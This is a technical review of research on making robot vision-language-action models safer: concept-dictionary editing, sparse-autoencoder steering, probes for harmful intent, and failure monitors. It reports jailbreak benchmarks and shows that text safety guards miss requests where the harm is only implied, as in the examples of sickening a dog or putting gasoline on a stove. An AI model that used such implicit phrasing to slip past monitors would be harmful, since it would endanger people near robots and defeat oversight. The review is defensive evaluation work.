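When the robot runs, SAFE-Dict writes the current h as a combination of as few concept directions as possible. The directions form the columns of a matrix $D$, and a fitting method called ElasticNet finds the coefficients:

$$z^{\star} = \arg\min_{z}\; \lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert z\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term rewards a close fit, the second pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the third keeps the fit stable when directions overlap. Fitting all the concepts together matters because a request about a watering can might otherwise score highly for gasoline, which also comes in cans. The sparsity term was essential. On a set of jailbreaks called BadRobot, 60% of attacks succeeded with $\alpha = 0.0001$ and 6% with the default of 0.01.

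The harm score adds up the coefficients of the concepts on the harmful list, each multiplied by its weight:

$$s(h) = \sum_{i \in \text{harmful}} w_i\,|z_i^{\star}| .$$

It uses absolute values, since a principal component has no natural sign. If the score exceeds a threshold $\tau = 0.85$, SAFE-Dict picks the $k = 8$ concepts that contribute most and reduces their coefficients by a fraction $\gamma = 0.6$. It then rebuilds the hidden state from the new coefficients $z'$ and adds back the residual, the part of h that the dictionary could not express:

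$$\tilde h = Dz' + (h - Dz^{\star}) = h - \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} z_i^{\star} u_i .$$

Without the residual, the edit would remove most of what the action head needs, because 128 directions can span at most 128 of OpenVLA's 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is asked to put a gasoline can on the stove. Gasoline has a weight of 0.95 and a coefficient of 0.8, and stove has a weight of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.6. The score is $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.06$, which is above the threshold of 0.85. SAFE-Dict therefore cuts the coefficients to 0.32 and 0.24, which would give a score of 0.42, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

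Now suppose someone asks the robot to carry the sealed gasoline can to the garage. The request is almost entirely about gasoline, so let gasoline's coefficient be 0.92. The score is then 0.87, and SAFE-Dict intervenes again, although the task is harmless. The request closely resembles one of the sentences that Wen and colleagues used to build the gasoline direction. With a slightly higher threshold, SAFE-Dict would not intervene.

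A request to move the gasoline can *away* from the stove involves the same two concepts, perhaps with the same coefficients, so it could also score 1.06. SAFE-Dict would then interfere with a robot that is removing the danger. No threshold can fix this, because the weights belong to single concepts and the sum has no term for how those concepts relate to each other. The list of dangerous objects may be short, as Wen and colleagues argue, but those objects can be arranged dangerously in many ways. Engineers could add an entry for "gasoline on a lit stove", but 128 concepts make 8,128 pairs, even before one distinguishes "on" from "away from".

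Implied harm causes the opposite error, in which a harmful request is missed. In the request to light the stove so that the cat unlearns a habit, the stove might contribute 0.30 to the score, as before. A cat is not dangerous in itself, so it would add almost nothing, and the total would stay far below the 0.85 threshold.

### What the tests measured

Only one of the four main tests, Libero-Harm, used a VLA. Wen and colleagues built it from simulated tabletop tasks in LIBERO, changing a few words of each instruction to make the same movements dangerous. A robot might have to put a gasoline-filled can on a lit stove, a poisoned mug on a plate, or a metal mug in a microwave. The other tests used VLMs as planners, which choose the robot's steps but do not produce its motor commands. BadRobot and RoboPAIR contain jailbreaks, and IS-Bench contains household tasks in which risks appear during the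 task.

| Test | Model | Measure | No defence | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | OpenVLA (VLA) | Attack success | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Harmless tasks | OpenVLA (VLA) | Task success | 78.6% | 75.8% |
| BadRobot | Llama-3.2-Vision (VLM) | Attack success | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| BadRobot | Qwen2-VL (VLM) | Attack success | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| RoboPAIR | LLaVA (VLM) | Attack success | 50.3% | 19.5% |
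| IS-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL (VLM) | Task success | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Dictionary from another dataset | Qwen2.5-VL (VLM) | Attack success | 73.4% | 27.6% |

Adding a safety prompt to OpenVLA reduced attack success on Libero-Harm to 41.2%. SAFE-Dict reduced it much further, while performance on harmless tasks fell by less than three percentage points. Results for π0.5 were similar. But the instructions in Libero-Harm name the hazard, and the dictionary contains directions for such hazards, so a list of forbidden words might also have done well.

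Attack success also falls whenever an edit stops the robot from working. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, found that small errors in OpenVLA's hidden states often make the arm stop and stay stopped. SAFE-Dict could therefore get a low attack success rate on OpenVLA by recognizing the word "gasoline" and then disrupting the policy. Performance on harmless tasks would hardly drop, because the edit would rarely trigger on them.

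Two of Wen and colleagues' controls leave this possibility open. When they shuffled the harm weights among the harmful concepts, attack success on Libero-Harm was 13.1%, far below 84.7%. When they gave every concept a weight of 1, attack success was 8.4%, almost the same as with the proper weights. The weights mattered more for IS-Bench, where equal weights cut task success from 59.2% to 52.1%.

In a more specific causal check in the appendix, Wen and colleagues kept the usual trigger but weakened only one concept at a time (knife, scissors, bleach bottle or gasoline). Unsafe behaviour on tasks involving that hazard fell by 50 to 64 percentage points, while success on matched harmless tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.7 points. So weakening a single concept's direction can produce most of the reduction in unsafe behaviour without damaging the robot's skills in general.

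However, in that check's harmless tasks, the hazard was absent or did not affect safety. If the scene has no gasoline, h contains little of the gasoline concept to weaken. A harder test would use tasks like carrying the sealed can and report them separately. The check also compares each edit only with no edit, not with an equally large change to h in a random direction, so it cannot show whether the robot stopped because the edit weakened the concept or because it disturbed h in general.

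The IS-Bench results are better evidence of a selective effect, though only for planners. A safety prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL's task success from 66.5% to 29.8%, while SAFE-Dict reduced it only to 59.2%. The "safe success rate" was 27.3% with no defence, 67.9% with the prompt and 72.5% with SAFE-Dict. The last two figures exceed the matching task success rates, so the safe success rate is presumably a share of completed tasks, not of all tasks. If so, the planner finished about 18% of all tasks safely with no defence, 20% with the prompt and 43% with SAFE-Dict, a gain that an edit would not produce if it merely disrupted the planner.

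Nearly all of the improvement came from precautions that the planner has to take before a risky step. It took 78.0% of these with SAFE-Dict, up from 19.4% without it. The planner took about half of the safety measures required after a risky step, such as turning something off again, with or without SAFE-Dict.

The dictionary is also much less effective on data other than the dataset it was built from. When Wen and colleagues built it on one dataset and used it on another, attack success fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% for a dictionary built on the target dataset. This is probably because the dictionary had no entries for some hazards in the new data, which Wen and colleagues list as a limitation. They tested a VLM, so the result may not hold for a VLA.

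SAFE-Dict edits h at the last decoder layer, just before the action head in OpenVLA. The same edit cannot affect the arm in π0.5, because the action expert reads stored information from the backbone's layers and, as Jin and colleagues point out, the model discards the last layer's output. A version for π0.5 has to edit an earlier layer or the action expert itself.

### Letting the network supply the concepts

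SAFE-Dict can weaken only the concepts that a person or language model has listed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its directions from the hidden states, without labels. It relies on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, and that only a few concepts are active at once.

An SAE has an encoder that turns h into a long list of feature values and a decoder that rebuilds h from them:

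$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the SAE has to learn features that reconstruct $h$ well when only a few are active. For OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues used 32,768 features for 4,096 dimensions, with about 64 active at once. Each feature has a decoder vector $d_i$, which corresponds to a concept direction $u_i$ in SAFE-Dict.

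The features come without labels, so researchers have to guess what each one represents. In a language model they can read the passages that activate a feature, but in a VLA they have to look at what the robot was doing when the feature was active. Jin and colleagues automated part of this. They found the turning points in the path of the robot's hand, grouped them into events such as grasping and releasing, and scored each feature by how sharply its value changed at those events.

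A robot can fail even when the SAE reconstructs h accurately. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variation in h, but when Jin and colleagues replaced h with the reconstruction, success on LIBERO dropped from 68% to zero. The same replacement at the last layer reduced success to 35%. A small error can make OpenVLA select the wrong action token, and these mistakes accumulate from step to step. π0.5, which has no such tokens, kept a success rate above 95% at every layer tested.

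Averaging over tokens can be just as damaging. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs. π0.5 succeeded 81% of the time when an SAE reconstructed its hidden state at each token separately, but 3% of the time when the SAE was trained on the average over tokens. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, did about equally well either way. Anyone who wants to edit hidden states for safety would therefore have to check the effect of averaging on each model.

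The usual way to limit such damage is to add only the *change* in the reconstruction to the original hidden state. If one multiplies the value of feature $i$ by a factor $a$, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + (a - 1)\,z_i\,d_i .$$

With $a = 0.4$, this is SAFE-Dict's edit with $\gamma = 0.6$. The two methods therefore apply their directions in nearly the same way and differ mainly in how they find them.

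### Steering robots with learned features

Researchers had steered VLAs through internal directions before they used SAEs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found directions in the feed-forward layers of π0 and OpenVLA that were linked to the speed and direction of movement. Changing them altered how simulated robots and a real arm behaved, without retraining.

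In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find a broader set of features, which represented basic movements, meanings and particular memorised training episodes. Steering these features changed what the robot did. They also found that fine-tuning on a small dataset increases memorisation, while larger datasets favour general features. This matters for safety because a feature that seems to represent gasoline may actually represent the few demonstrations that contained a gasoline can.

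The effect of removing a single feature depends heavily on its location in the model. Jin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time. In OpenVLA's last layer, this lowered success by an average of 19 percentage points for the features that best matched events, and not at all for random ones. In π0.5's vision-language backbone, no removal lowered success by more than three points. In its action expert, removing one highly ranked feature usually reduced success from 96% to almost zero.

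Grant and colleagues saw the same extremes across more models. Removing a feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, probably because several features carry the same information. But in most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of removals cut success by half or more. Both extremes are bad for safety, because editing the backbone may leave other copies of the dangerous concept in place, while editing the action expert may leave the robot unable to do anything.

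Smaller changes can be more useful. When Jin and colleagues increased one feature in π0.5's action expert by 50%, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and completed all 30 trials. Changing a different feature on another task added 7.2 cm, and the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. The first feature came from a random sample, not from their ranking method. They also could not calculate the right strength for a change. Success changed abruptly over a narrow range of $a$. For tests on a real arm, they restricted the range of $a$ because a badly chosen value could cause large, dangerous movements.

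Some concepts also can't be represented by a single direction. The position of a gripper, for example, varies in three dimensions, and an SAE tends to split it into many features that each cover a small region. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a version that groups three numbers into one feature. Both methods were trained on about 52 million activations, which makes the comparison unusually fair to SAEs.

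Researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket, then edited two or three features per task to make it fetch a different one. The robot placed the substitute object in the basket in 75.0% of 60 trials with SAE features and in 93.3% with grouped features. This is the most precise control so far over *which* object a robot handles, and a safety system could conceivably use it to make an arm pick up a spoon instead of a knife. But the researchers chose the features separately for each pair of objects, and a household robot will meet many more pairs than they tested.

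Grant and colleagues found reason to doubt that object features represent only objects. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them into its action expert during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm followed the path from the recorded task, regardless of the scene in front of it. On a real arm, they moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm before inserting the activations, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Objects tend to appear in their usual places in training data, so a direction labelled "gasoline" could partly represent "the left side of the table". Weakening that direction might then fail when the gasoline can is somewhere else.

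### Does any learned feature concern harm?

None of the SAE studies on VLAs reports a feature for harm or harmful intent. The 79 concepts that Grant and colleagues found all concern motion, objects and space. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) classifies the features of π0, π0.5 and a third VLA as memorised, reactive or predictive, with no category for danger. Jin and colleagues say it remains unclear what the individual features they found represent.

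The closest work identifies features linked to failure. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores each feature by whether it is more active in successful runs or in runs where the robot acts on a mistaken idea of the scene, and trains the policy to unlearn the features tied to mistakes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses sparse features to detect failures. But failure is different from harm, since a robot can succeed at a harmful task, such as placing a can of gasoline on a lit burner.

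This approach is further developed for language models. *REINS* (2026) identifies SAE features that promote harmful answers and others that lead to safe refusals, then suppresses the former and strengthens the latter. Strengthening refusal alone was often not enough when the request was elaborately disguised. Some earlier methods appeared safe only because they had made the model's output collapse, much as a robot arm can appear safe because it has frozen. A VLA such as OpenVLA has no trained refusal to strengthen, so only the suppression step would transfer directly.

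VLAs may still have features for harm that nobody has found. Researchers trained these SAEs on data from robots doing ordinary tasks, and a feature for malice would not help reconstruct data that contains no malicious requests. A fairer search would run matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests through the VLA and look for features whose activation changes with the reason for the request.

Even if such a feature exists, weakening it may not change what the robot does. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked normally. If the arm's movement doesn't depend on the word "don't", it may not depend on the reason for a request either. SAFE-Dict can stop a robot from putting gasoline on a stove because the robot has to represent the gasoline to pick it up, but the robot doesn't need to represent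 malice to turn a knob.

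## Does harmful intent remain readable after robot training?

A VLA may still represent malice even if its movements don't depend on it. Its base VLM was trained on a great deal of text about people harming each other, and some of that knowledge may remain in the hidden states after robot training. If so, a probe could detect a harmful purpose that doesn't affect the arm's movements, and a separate mechanism could stop the arm. Karne and Balaji tested this with their kitchen tasks, in which only the reason changes.

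### One task, four versions of the reason

The five tasks come from LIBERO-Goal, a part of LIBERO in which every task starts in the same simulated kitchen. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote 15 harmful reasons for each task. Each reason had three harmful versions and a harmless control of about the same length. One harmful version implied the harm, one stated it as a fact, and one announced it as the goal. Two language models then checked whether the harm depended on the task and needed no object from outside the scene. Of the 75 reasons, 51 passed.

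One task is to put cream cheese in a bowl, and one of the reasons involves a dog that eats from the bowl. The quotations below come from that example, but the percentages cover all five tasks.

| Version | Part of the instruction | Annotators saw harmful intent | Text guards flagged it | π0.5 completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "maria is making a bagel spread for her book club tonight" | 10% | 0% | 97.1% |
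| Implied | "he has a very sensitive stomach with rich dairy" | 82% | 0–6% | 95.4% |
| Stated | "high-fat dairy like this causes pancreatitis in dogs" | 96% | 0–33% | 96.6% |
| Announced | "i want to make buddy the dog seriously ill" | 100% | 92–98% | 95.4% |

For the robot runs, Karne and Balaji randomly picked seven reasons per task and tried each version from five starting layouts, for a total of 175 runs per version. π0.5 completed 170 of the control runs and 167 to 169 of the runs for each harmful version.

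π0.5 does depend on the instruction in these tasks, because the scene alone doesn't reveal which one to do. When Grant and colleagues gave it an empty instruction on LIBERO-Goal, its success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. So the model needs the words about the cream cheese and the bowl, but the sentence about the dog made no clear difference.

The three text guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Karne and Balaji first set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. With WildGuard in place, 95% of the implied-harm runs completed the task without being flagged. WildGuard flagged nothing even when the instruction stated the harm as a fact.

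A threshold set on chat prompts may not suit a robot, so Karne and Balaji recalibrated the guards on harmless robot instructions. This helped mainly with stated harm. At false-positive rates of 1.4% to 2.8%, the guards still missed between 50% and 90% of the implied-harm runs. Allowing about 10% false positives reduced that to between 13% and 62%, but Qwen3Guard then flagged 13 of the 51 harmless controls, far too many for a robot whose requests are nearly all harmless.

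Karne and Balaji also tried gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a larger guard that reasons about a written policy before classifying a request. It flagged at most one of the 51 implied requests. They suspect that guards do badly here because developers built them for chat, where people usually state the goal of a harmful request. A robot request may be harmful solely because of who is nearby or what will happen next. A guard that first predicts the consequences of the act might do better, but they did not test one.

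### Why OpenVLA-OFT only looked safe

OpenVLA-OFT completed none of its 280 runs with implied or stated harm, including the 140 in which the speaker stated the harm, but it also failed all 140 runs with a harmless reason. A test made up only of harmful requests would give it an attack success rate of zero without showing that it fails harmless requests too.

Karne and Balaji checked whether a fault in their set-up caused the model's failures. The model completed the task in 19 of 20 runs with the bare instruction, and did equally well with 20 filler words added. It succeeded in all 40 runs with a short phrase such as "for dinner tonight", and in 69% of runs with reworded instructions. But adding a harmless reason of 12 to 14 words made it fail. Its fine-tuning data paired each task with one fixed sentence, so it had never received an instruction that included a reason. Its movements were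 also nearly the same whatever the reason.

The harmless controls exposed this, and benchmarks that pair safe and unsafe scenes rely on the same comparison. If OpenVLA-OFT handled long instructions better, it would probably carry out the harmful ones too.

### What the probes found

Karne and Balaji then looked for harmful intent in the hidden states of two model families, each made up of a language model, a VLM built on it, and a VLA built on that VLM. One family was Llama-2, Prismatic and OpenVLA-OFT, and the other was Gemma, PaliGemma and π0.5. They trained their linear probes only on announced harm and the controls, so the training data included no examples of implied or stated harm.

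In the language models and VLMs, the probes had AUROCs close to 1.0 for all three harmful versions. Robot training lowered them by these amounts:

| Version | Prismatic to OpenVLA-OFT | PaliGemma to π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Stated | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Announced | 0.14 | 0.03 |

A probe on π0.5 still ranks an implied-harm request above a harmless one about four times in five. Announced harm remains almost fully readable in π0.5, possibly because the model also trained on web data. If so, the web data did much less to keep implied harm readable.

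The π0.5 probe was much worse as a monitor than its AUROC suggests. It flagged 12% of implied requests and only 16% of announced ones, although its AUROC for announced harm was about 0.97. For example, a probe could score 44 of 45 harmless instructions below every harmful one but give the 45th the highest score of all. Each harmful instruction would outscore 44 of the 45 harmless ones, so the AUROC would be 0.98. But a threshold that allows no false alarms would have to be above the highest harmless score, so the probe would flag nothing. Karne and Balaji had only 40 to 47 harmless instructions for setting each threshold, so one unusually high score could have had a similar effect. They treat these flag rates as only indicative.

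### Did training weaken intent or vocabulary?

A bag-of-words classifier, which records the words in an instruction but not their order, did almost as well as the probes on the original language models. Its AUROC was 0.97 for implied harm, 0.99 for stated harm and 1.00 for announced harm. As a monitor, it flagged 57% of requests with implied harm and no controls, far better than the π0.5 probe. In the published examples, the harmful reasons mention pets, a child and illness, while the controls mention dinner and guests. The near-perfect probes may therefore have detected vocabulary rather than intent.

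Karne and Balaji reply that vocabulary cannot explain the drop after robot training, because every model received the same text. This is a good argument that something in the hidden states changed, but it doesn't establish that the models ever represented harmful intent. Robot training might have weakened the traces of words such as "stomach" and "dairy", which rarely matter for moving objects, and that alone could lower the AUROC.

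A fairer comparison would use the same vocabulary in both versions. For example, the harmless speaker could explain that Buddy has a sensitive stomach and can't eat rich dairy, so he is staying outside while she bakes. If a probe still distinguished the two versions in PaliGemma but not in π0.5, that would be much stronger evidence that information about intent is lost. Karne and Balaji leave such controls to future work.

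When their search for the best layer included every layer, it chose layers near the input for both VLAs, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. This is unsurprising, since the vectors at the input mostly encode the words themselves. They therefore excluded the first quarter of the layers in every model. The search then chose layers 12 to 14 for PaliGemma. For π0.5, it mostly chose layer 4, the earliest allowed, and layer 6. Perhaps PaliGemma computes something about harm in its middle layers, while the π0.5 probe detects leftover information about the words. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just five choices per model.

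Robot training may also have changed how the information is encoded or where it is stored. A linear probe can miss a pattern that a small neural network would find, and an average over the instruction's tokens leaves out anything stored at the image or action positions.

Finally, both VLAs had been narrowly fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the study cannot separate the effect of that fine-tuning from the effect of general robot training. Probing π0.5 before its LIBERO fine-tuning would help. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a different signal, how much of a task remains. That signal was easier to read in π0.5 than in PaliGemma, and fine-tuning made little further difference. General robot training can therefore strengthen a signal related to movement, but it is still unknown whether general training or the LIBERO fine-tuning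 makes harmful intent harder to read.

### Robot training damages other knowledge too

If robot training made harmful intent unreadable, that would fit a broader loss of image and text understanding. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was built from, on 12 tests of such understanding. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them, including one on reading text in photographs, where Prismatic scored 42.5. π0.5 also did poorly on most of the tests, even though its training included web data.

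Some of those zeros may reflect trouble producing an answer more than lost knowledge, since OpenVLA scored zero on the English version of MMBench, a general test, but 43.0 on the Chinese version. However, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) probed the hidden states directly in *Don't Blind Your VLA* and found that ordinary robot fine-tuning also degrades a model's visual representations.

Much of the loss seems avoidable. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, found that accuracy on a standard set of questions about images fell from 53.8% in PaliGemma to 8.2% in π0.5. They then combined the two models' weights. For each layer, they took the change that robot training had made to the weights, $\Delta = \theta_{\text{VLA}} - \theta_{\text{VLM}}$, and split it into separate directions with a singular value decomposition. The merged weights are

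$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction of change and $\alpha_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. Aissi and colleagues trained only the coefficients $\alpha_k$, to preserve both the VLM's text and the VLA's movements.

The merged π0.5 answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. It succeeded on 88% to 93% of tasks in three parts of LIBERO, compared with 88% to 96% for the original model. Merging required finer control than a single coefficient per layer, because with only one the model recovered much of its language ability but succeeded on fewer than 7% of robot tasks.

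Other remedies protect the VLM's knowledge during training. Hancock and colleagues write the robot's movements as ordinary text, so training needs only small changes to the weights. Their model kept over 85% of the original VLM's performance, but typically took 6.1 seconds to generate a round of actions. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) penalizes hidden states that drift from those of the original VLM and adds a loss that links movements to words. Success on a harder version of LIBERO rose from 61.0% with standard training to 71.9%.

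None of these studies tested whether harmful intent remains readable. The obvious next step is to run Karne and Balaji's probes, with matched vocabulary, on the merged and anchored models.

### A readable signal may not affect the arm

Restoring the signal would help a monitor but might not change what the robot does. In *Beyond Behaviour*, Vo and Phung (2026) studied this gap with visible danger by showing three VLAs (VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA) 1,506 videos of household robots causing harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a fire. Each model processed one frame at a time, with the instruction "complete the household task".

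Vo and Phung measured how unusual each change in the hidden state was. Let $\delta_j$ be the change per second in the $j$th number of h between two sampled frames, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be the mean and standard deviation of that change in calm frames, before any harm is visible. Apart from a small stabilising term, their "transition surprise" is

$$Q = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(\delta_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}}.$$

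In the vision and language parts of all three models, Q rose as the harm approached and peaked when the harm became visible. The action heads responded less.

But a falling mug changes the picture quickly whether or not it hurts anyone, so Vo and Phung compared frames from the same second of a video, and separately compared frames with similar amounts of motion and change in appearance. In one of the two video sets, matching by time removed the rise before impact but left the peak. Matching by motion and appearance reduced the effect in vision and language to about a third of its size. The clearest remaining signal was in GR00T N1.7, whose language states stayed unusual after the harm began even when frames also matched in timing and type of danger. This doesn't establish that the model recognized danger, because Q measures only how unusual a change is.

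Vo and Phung also tested whether each model's first action would bring the gripper closer to the danger. They rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the danger in a simulator, then divided the reduction in distance between them by the distance the gripper moved. A gripper that moves 5 cm and ends up 4 cm closer scores 0.8. Most actions went towards the danger, but X-VLA's showed no clear tendency in one of the video sets. However, Vo and Phung did not run this test on calm frames, so the arm may have been reaching for the most prominent object, which was often where the harm occurred.

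Object positions make a cleaner test because a simulator records their true values. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a four-layer neural network, to predict object positions from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. They then rearranged the objects and compared the probe's error with the gripper's distance from the object when it first closed. In successful runs, the probe's error was 3.4 cm and the gripper's distance was 7.8 cm. In failed runs, the gripper closed 34.9 cm from the object, but the probe's error was only 10.4 cm (the paper also gives 12.4 cm).

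The hidden states contained a better estimate of the object's position than the arm's movement reflected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies entirely in the action head. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe's error also tripled in failed runs, and a gripper that is 10 cm off will miss a cup. The surviving information was still useful, since their system uses the probe to detect failed grasps and steer the arm away from places where it has failed repeatedly. This raised success on a set of disturbed LIBERO scenes from 69.6% to 74.1%.

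The same gap appears with instructions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. π0.5 went for the newly named object in 13.0% of simulated trials and for the old one in 86.5%. On a real robot, the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%. Yet linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning. These probes used the instruction's tokens, which include the object's name, so they too may have detected little more than a word.

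The training data probably explains the difference from LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 does need the instruction. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated tasks, each scene normally goes with one target, so the model can learn which object to pick up from the image alone, which it cannot do in LIBERO-Goal. By the same logic, a robot will probably respond to the reason for a request only if its training includes cases where the reason changes the correct movement.

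### What would show that a model uses a signal?

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. A signal is weakly decodable if a probe can read it on data similar to the probe's training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe is still correct when the relevant part of the input is changed. It is steerable if changing the signal inside the model changes the action as expected.

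A probe on the first layer of π0.5's language model predicted task progress with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But changing the object named in the instruction barely affected the prediction, so the probe was probably relying on the image alone. A probe at a later layer, trained on such changes, did respond to them, but its $R^2$ was only 0.33.

To test steering, they moved the hidden state along the first probe's weights $w$:

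$$\tilde h = h + \frac{s' - s}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $s$ is the current value of the signal and $s'$ the desired one. If $w = (3, 4)$ and the signal should rise by 0.2, the edit adds $(0.024, 0.032)$ to h. The edit did not register at later layers, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. This is evidence against that particular direction, and π0.5 might still use progress in another form.

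Grant and colleagues found a signal that does pass this kind of test. In four of five VLAs, editing the hidden states at the instruction's positions made the robot choose the right task with no instruction. Random edits of the same size did not have this effect, and neither did edits taken from the wrong task.

A monitor outside the policy can stop the arm directly, so it needs only a signal it can read reliably, even if the arm doesn't use that signal. Methods that edit h need a signal that the action head uses, because editing one it ignores has no effect. π0.5 currently behaves the same way whether or not the intent is harmful, so there is no response to harmful intent to explain.

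Testing whether a policy uses the harm signal would therefore require one that has learned to withdraw from harmful requests. Researchers could take the harmless bagel request and shift h to the value found with the request to poison the dog. The arm should then withdraw, while a random shift of the same size should leave it working. They should also remove the harm signal from the dog request to see whether the arm completes the task. That result would be more convincing, since almost any damage can stop a robot but damage rarely makes one complete a task.

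## Can hidden states warn of unsafe motion while the robot acts?

A probe can check an instruction once, before the arm moves, because the instruction stays the same for the whole task. But unsafe motion can develop within seconds, so a monitor has to look for it at every step. Most of the monitors researchers have built for this purpose since 2025 detect task failure, which a simulator can label automatically.

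A robot can fail at a task without causing harm, for example by dropping a sponge on the way to the sink, and it can also succeed at a harmful task. A good failure monitor would raise an alarm only in the first case, so the dangers a monitor can detect depend on how its training data is labeled.

### Turning hidden states into a running score

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern that most later monitors follow. Each time the policy produces an action, SAFE copies the last layer's hidden states, just before the policy converts them into movement. OpenVLA has one hidden-state vector for each of its seven action tokens. π0 has one for every action in the chunk at every denoising step, so 50 actions and ten steps give 500 vectors. SAFE pools these into a single vector $e_t$, for example by averaging them or keeping only the first or last.

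A small network then turns the sequence of vectors into a score. One version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next:

$$s_t = \sigma\big(\text{LSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_t)\big).$$

The other version has no memory. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so the total can only rise. Either network takes less than a millisecond per step.

Each episode has one label for whether the robot failed the task. In training, every step of a failed episode counts as a failure, including steps where the robot was doing well.

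LIBERO stops an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues therefore compared all episodes of a task at the length of the shortest one. They held out three of ten LIBERO tasks, and one of four tasks for each robot in SimplerEnv, another simulator. The table gives AUROCs for the version without memory.

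| Policy and simulator | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs tokens. In the two rows where another method did better, that method compared ten sampled actions at every step, which makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST more than twice as slow.

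Results on a real arm were much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, and no method had an AUROC above 0.64 on the unseen tasks.

The likely reason is that failures vary more on the real robot than in simulation. When the researchers plotted π0-FAST's hidden states in simulation, failures from different tasks fell into one region, which they call the "failure zone". But most of those failures looked alike, with the actions becoming unstable and the arm leaving the camera's view. On the real robot, the plot did not clearly separate successes from failures. The pattern shared across simulated tasks therefore probably reflects, in part, one typical way of failing.

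### Why a 1% false-alarm rate is too high

A monitor that checks at every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and an episode lasts 300 steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95 .$$

To bring that down to 1% per episode, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 30,000.

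Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so false alarms come in clusters and affect fewer episodes than independent errors would. They can still be far too common. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested linear probes with the warning threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with an undisturbed camera image. On those episodes, the best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode, although warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps. OpenVLA fails about four in ten such episodes, so some of the warnings may have been right, but a robot that stops three times per task would be impractical.

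The remedy is to set the threshold on whole episodes. Conformal prediction does this by ranking a new case among past ones. For example, a developer can record the highest score in each of 99 successful episodes that the monitor did not train on, then set the threshold at the 95th of these values, counting from the lowest. If a new successful episode comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This limit holds for any number of steps, because the highest score is taken over the whole episode.

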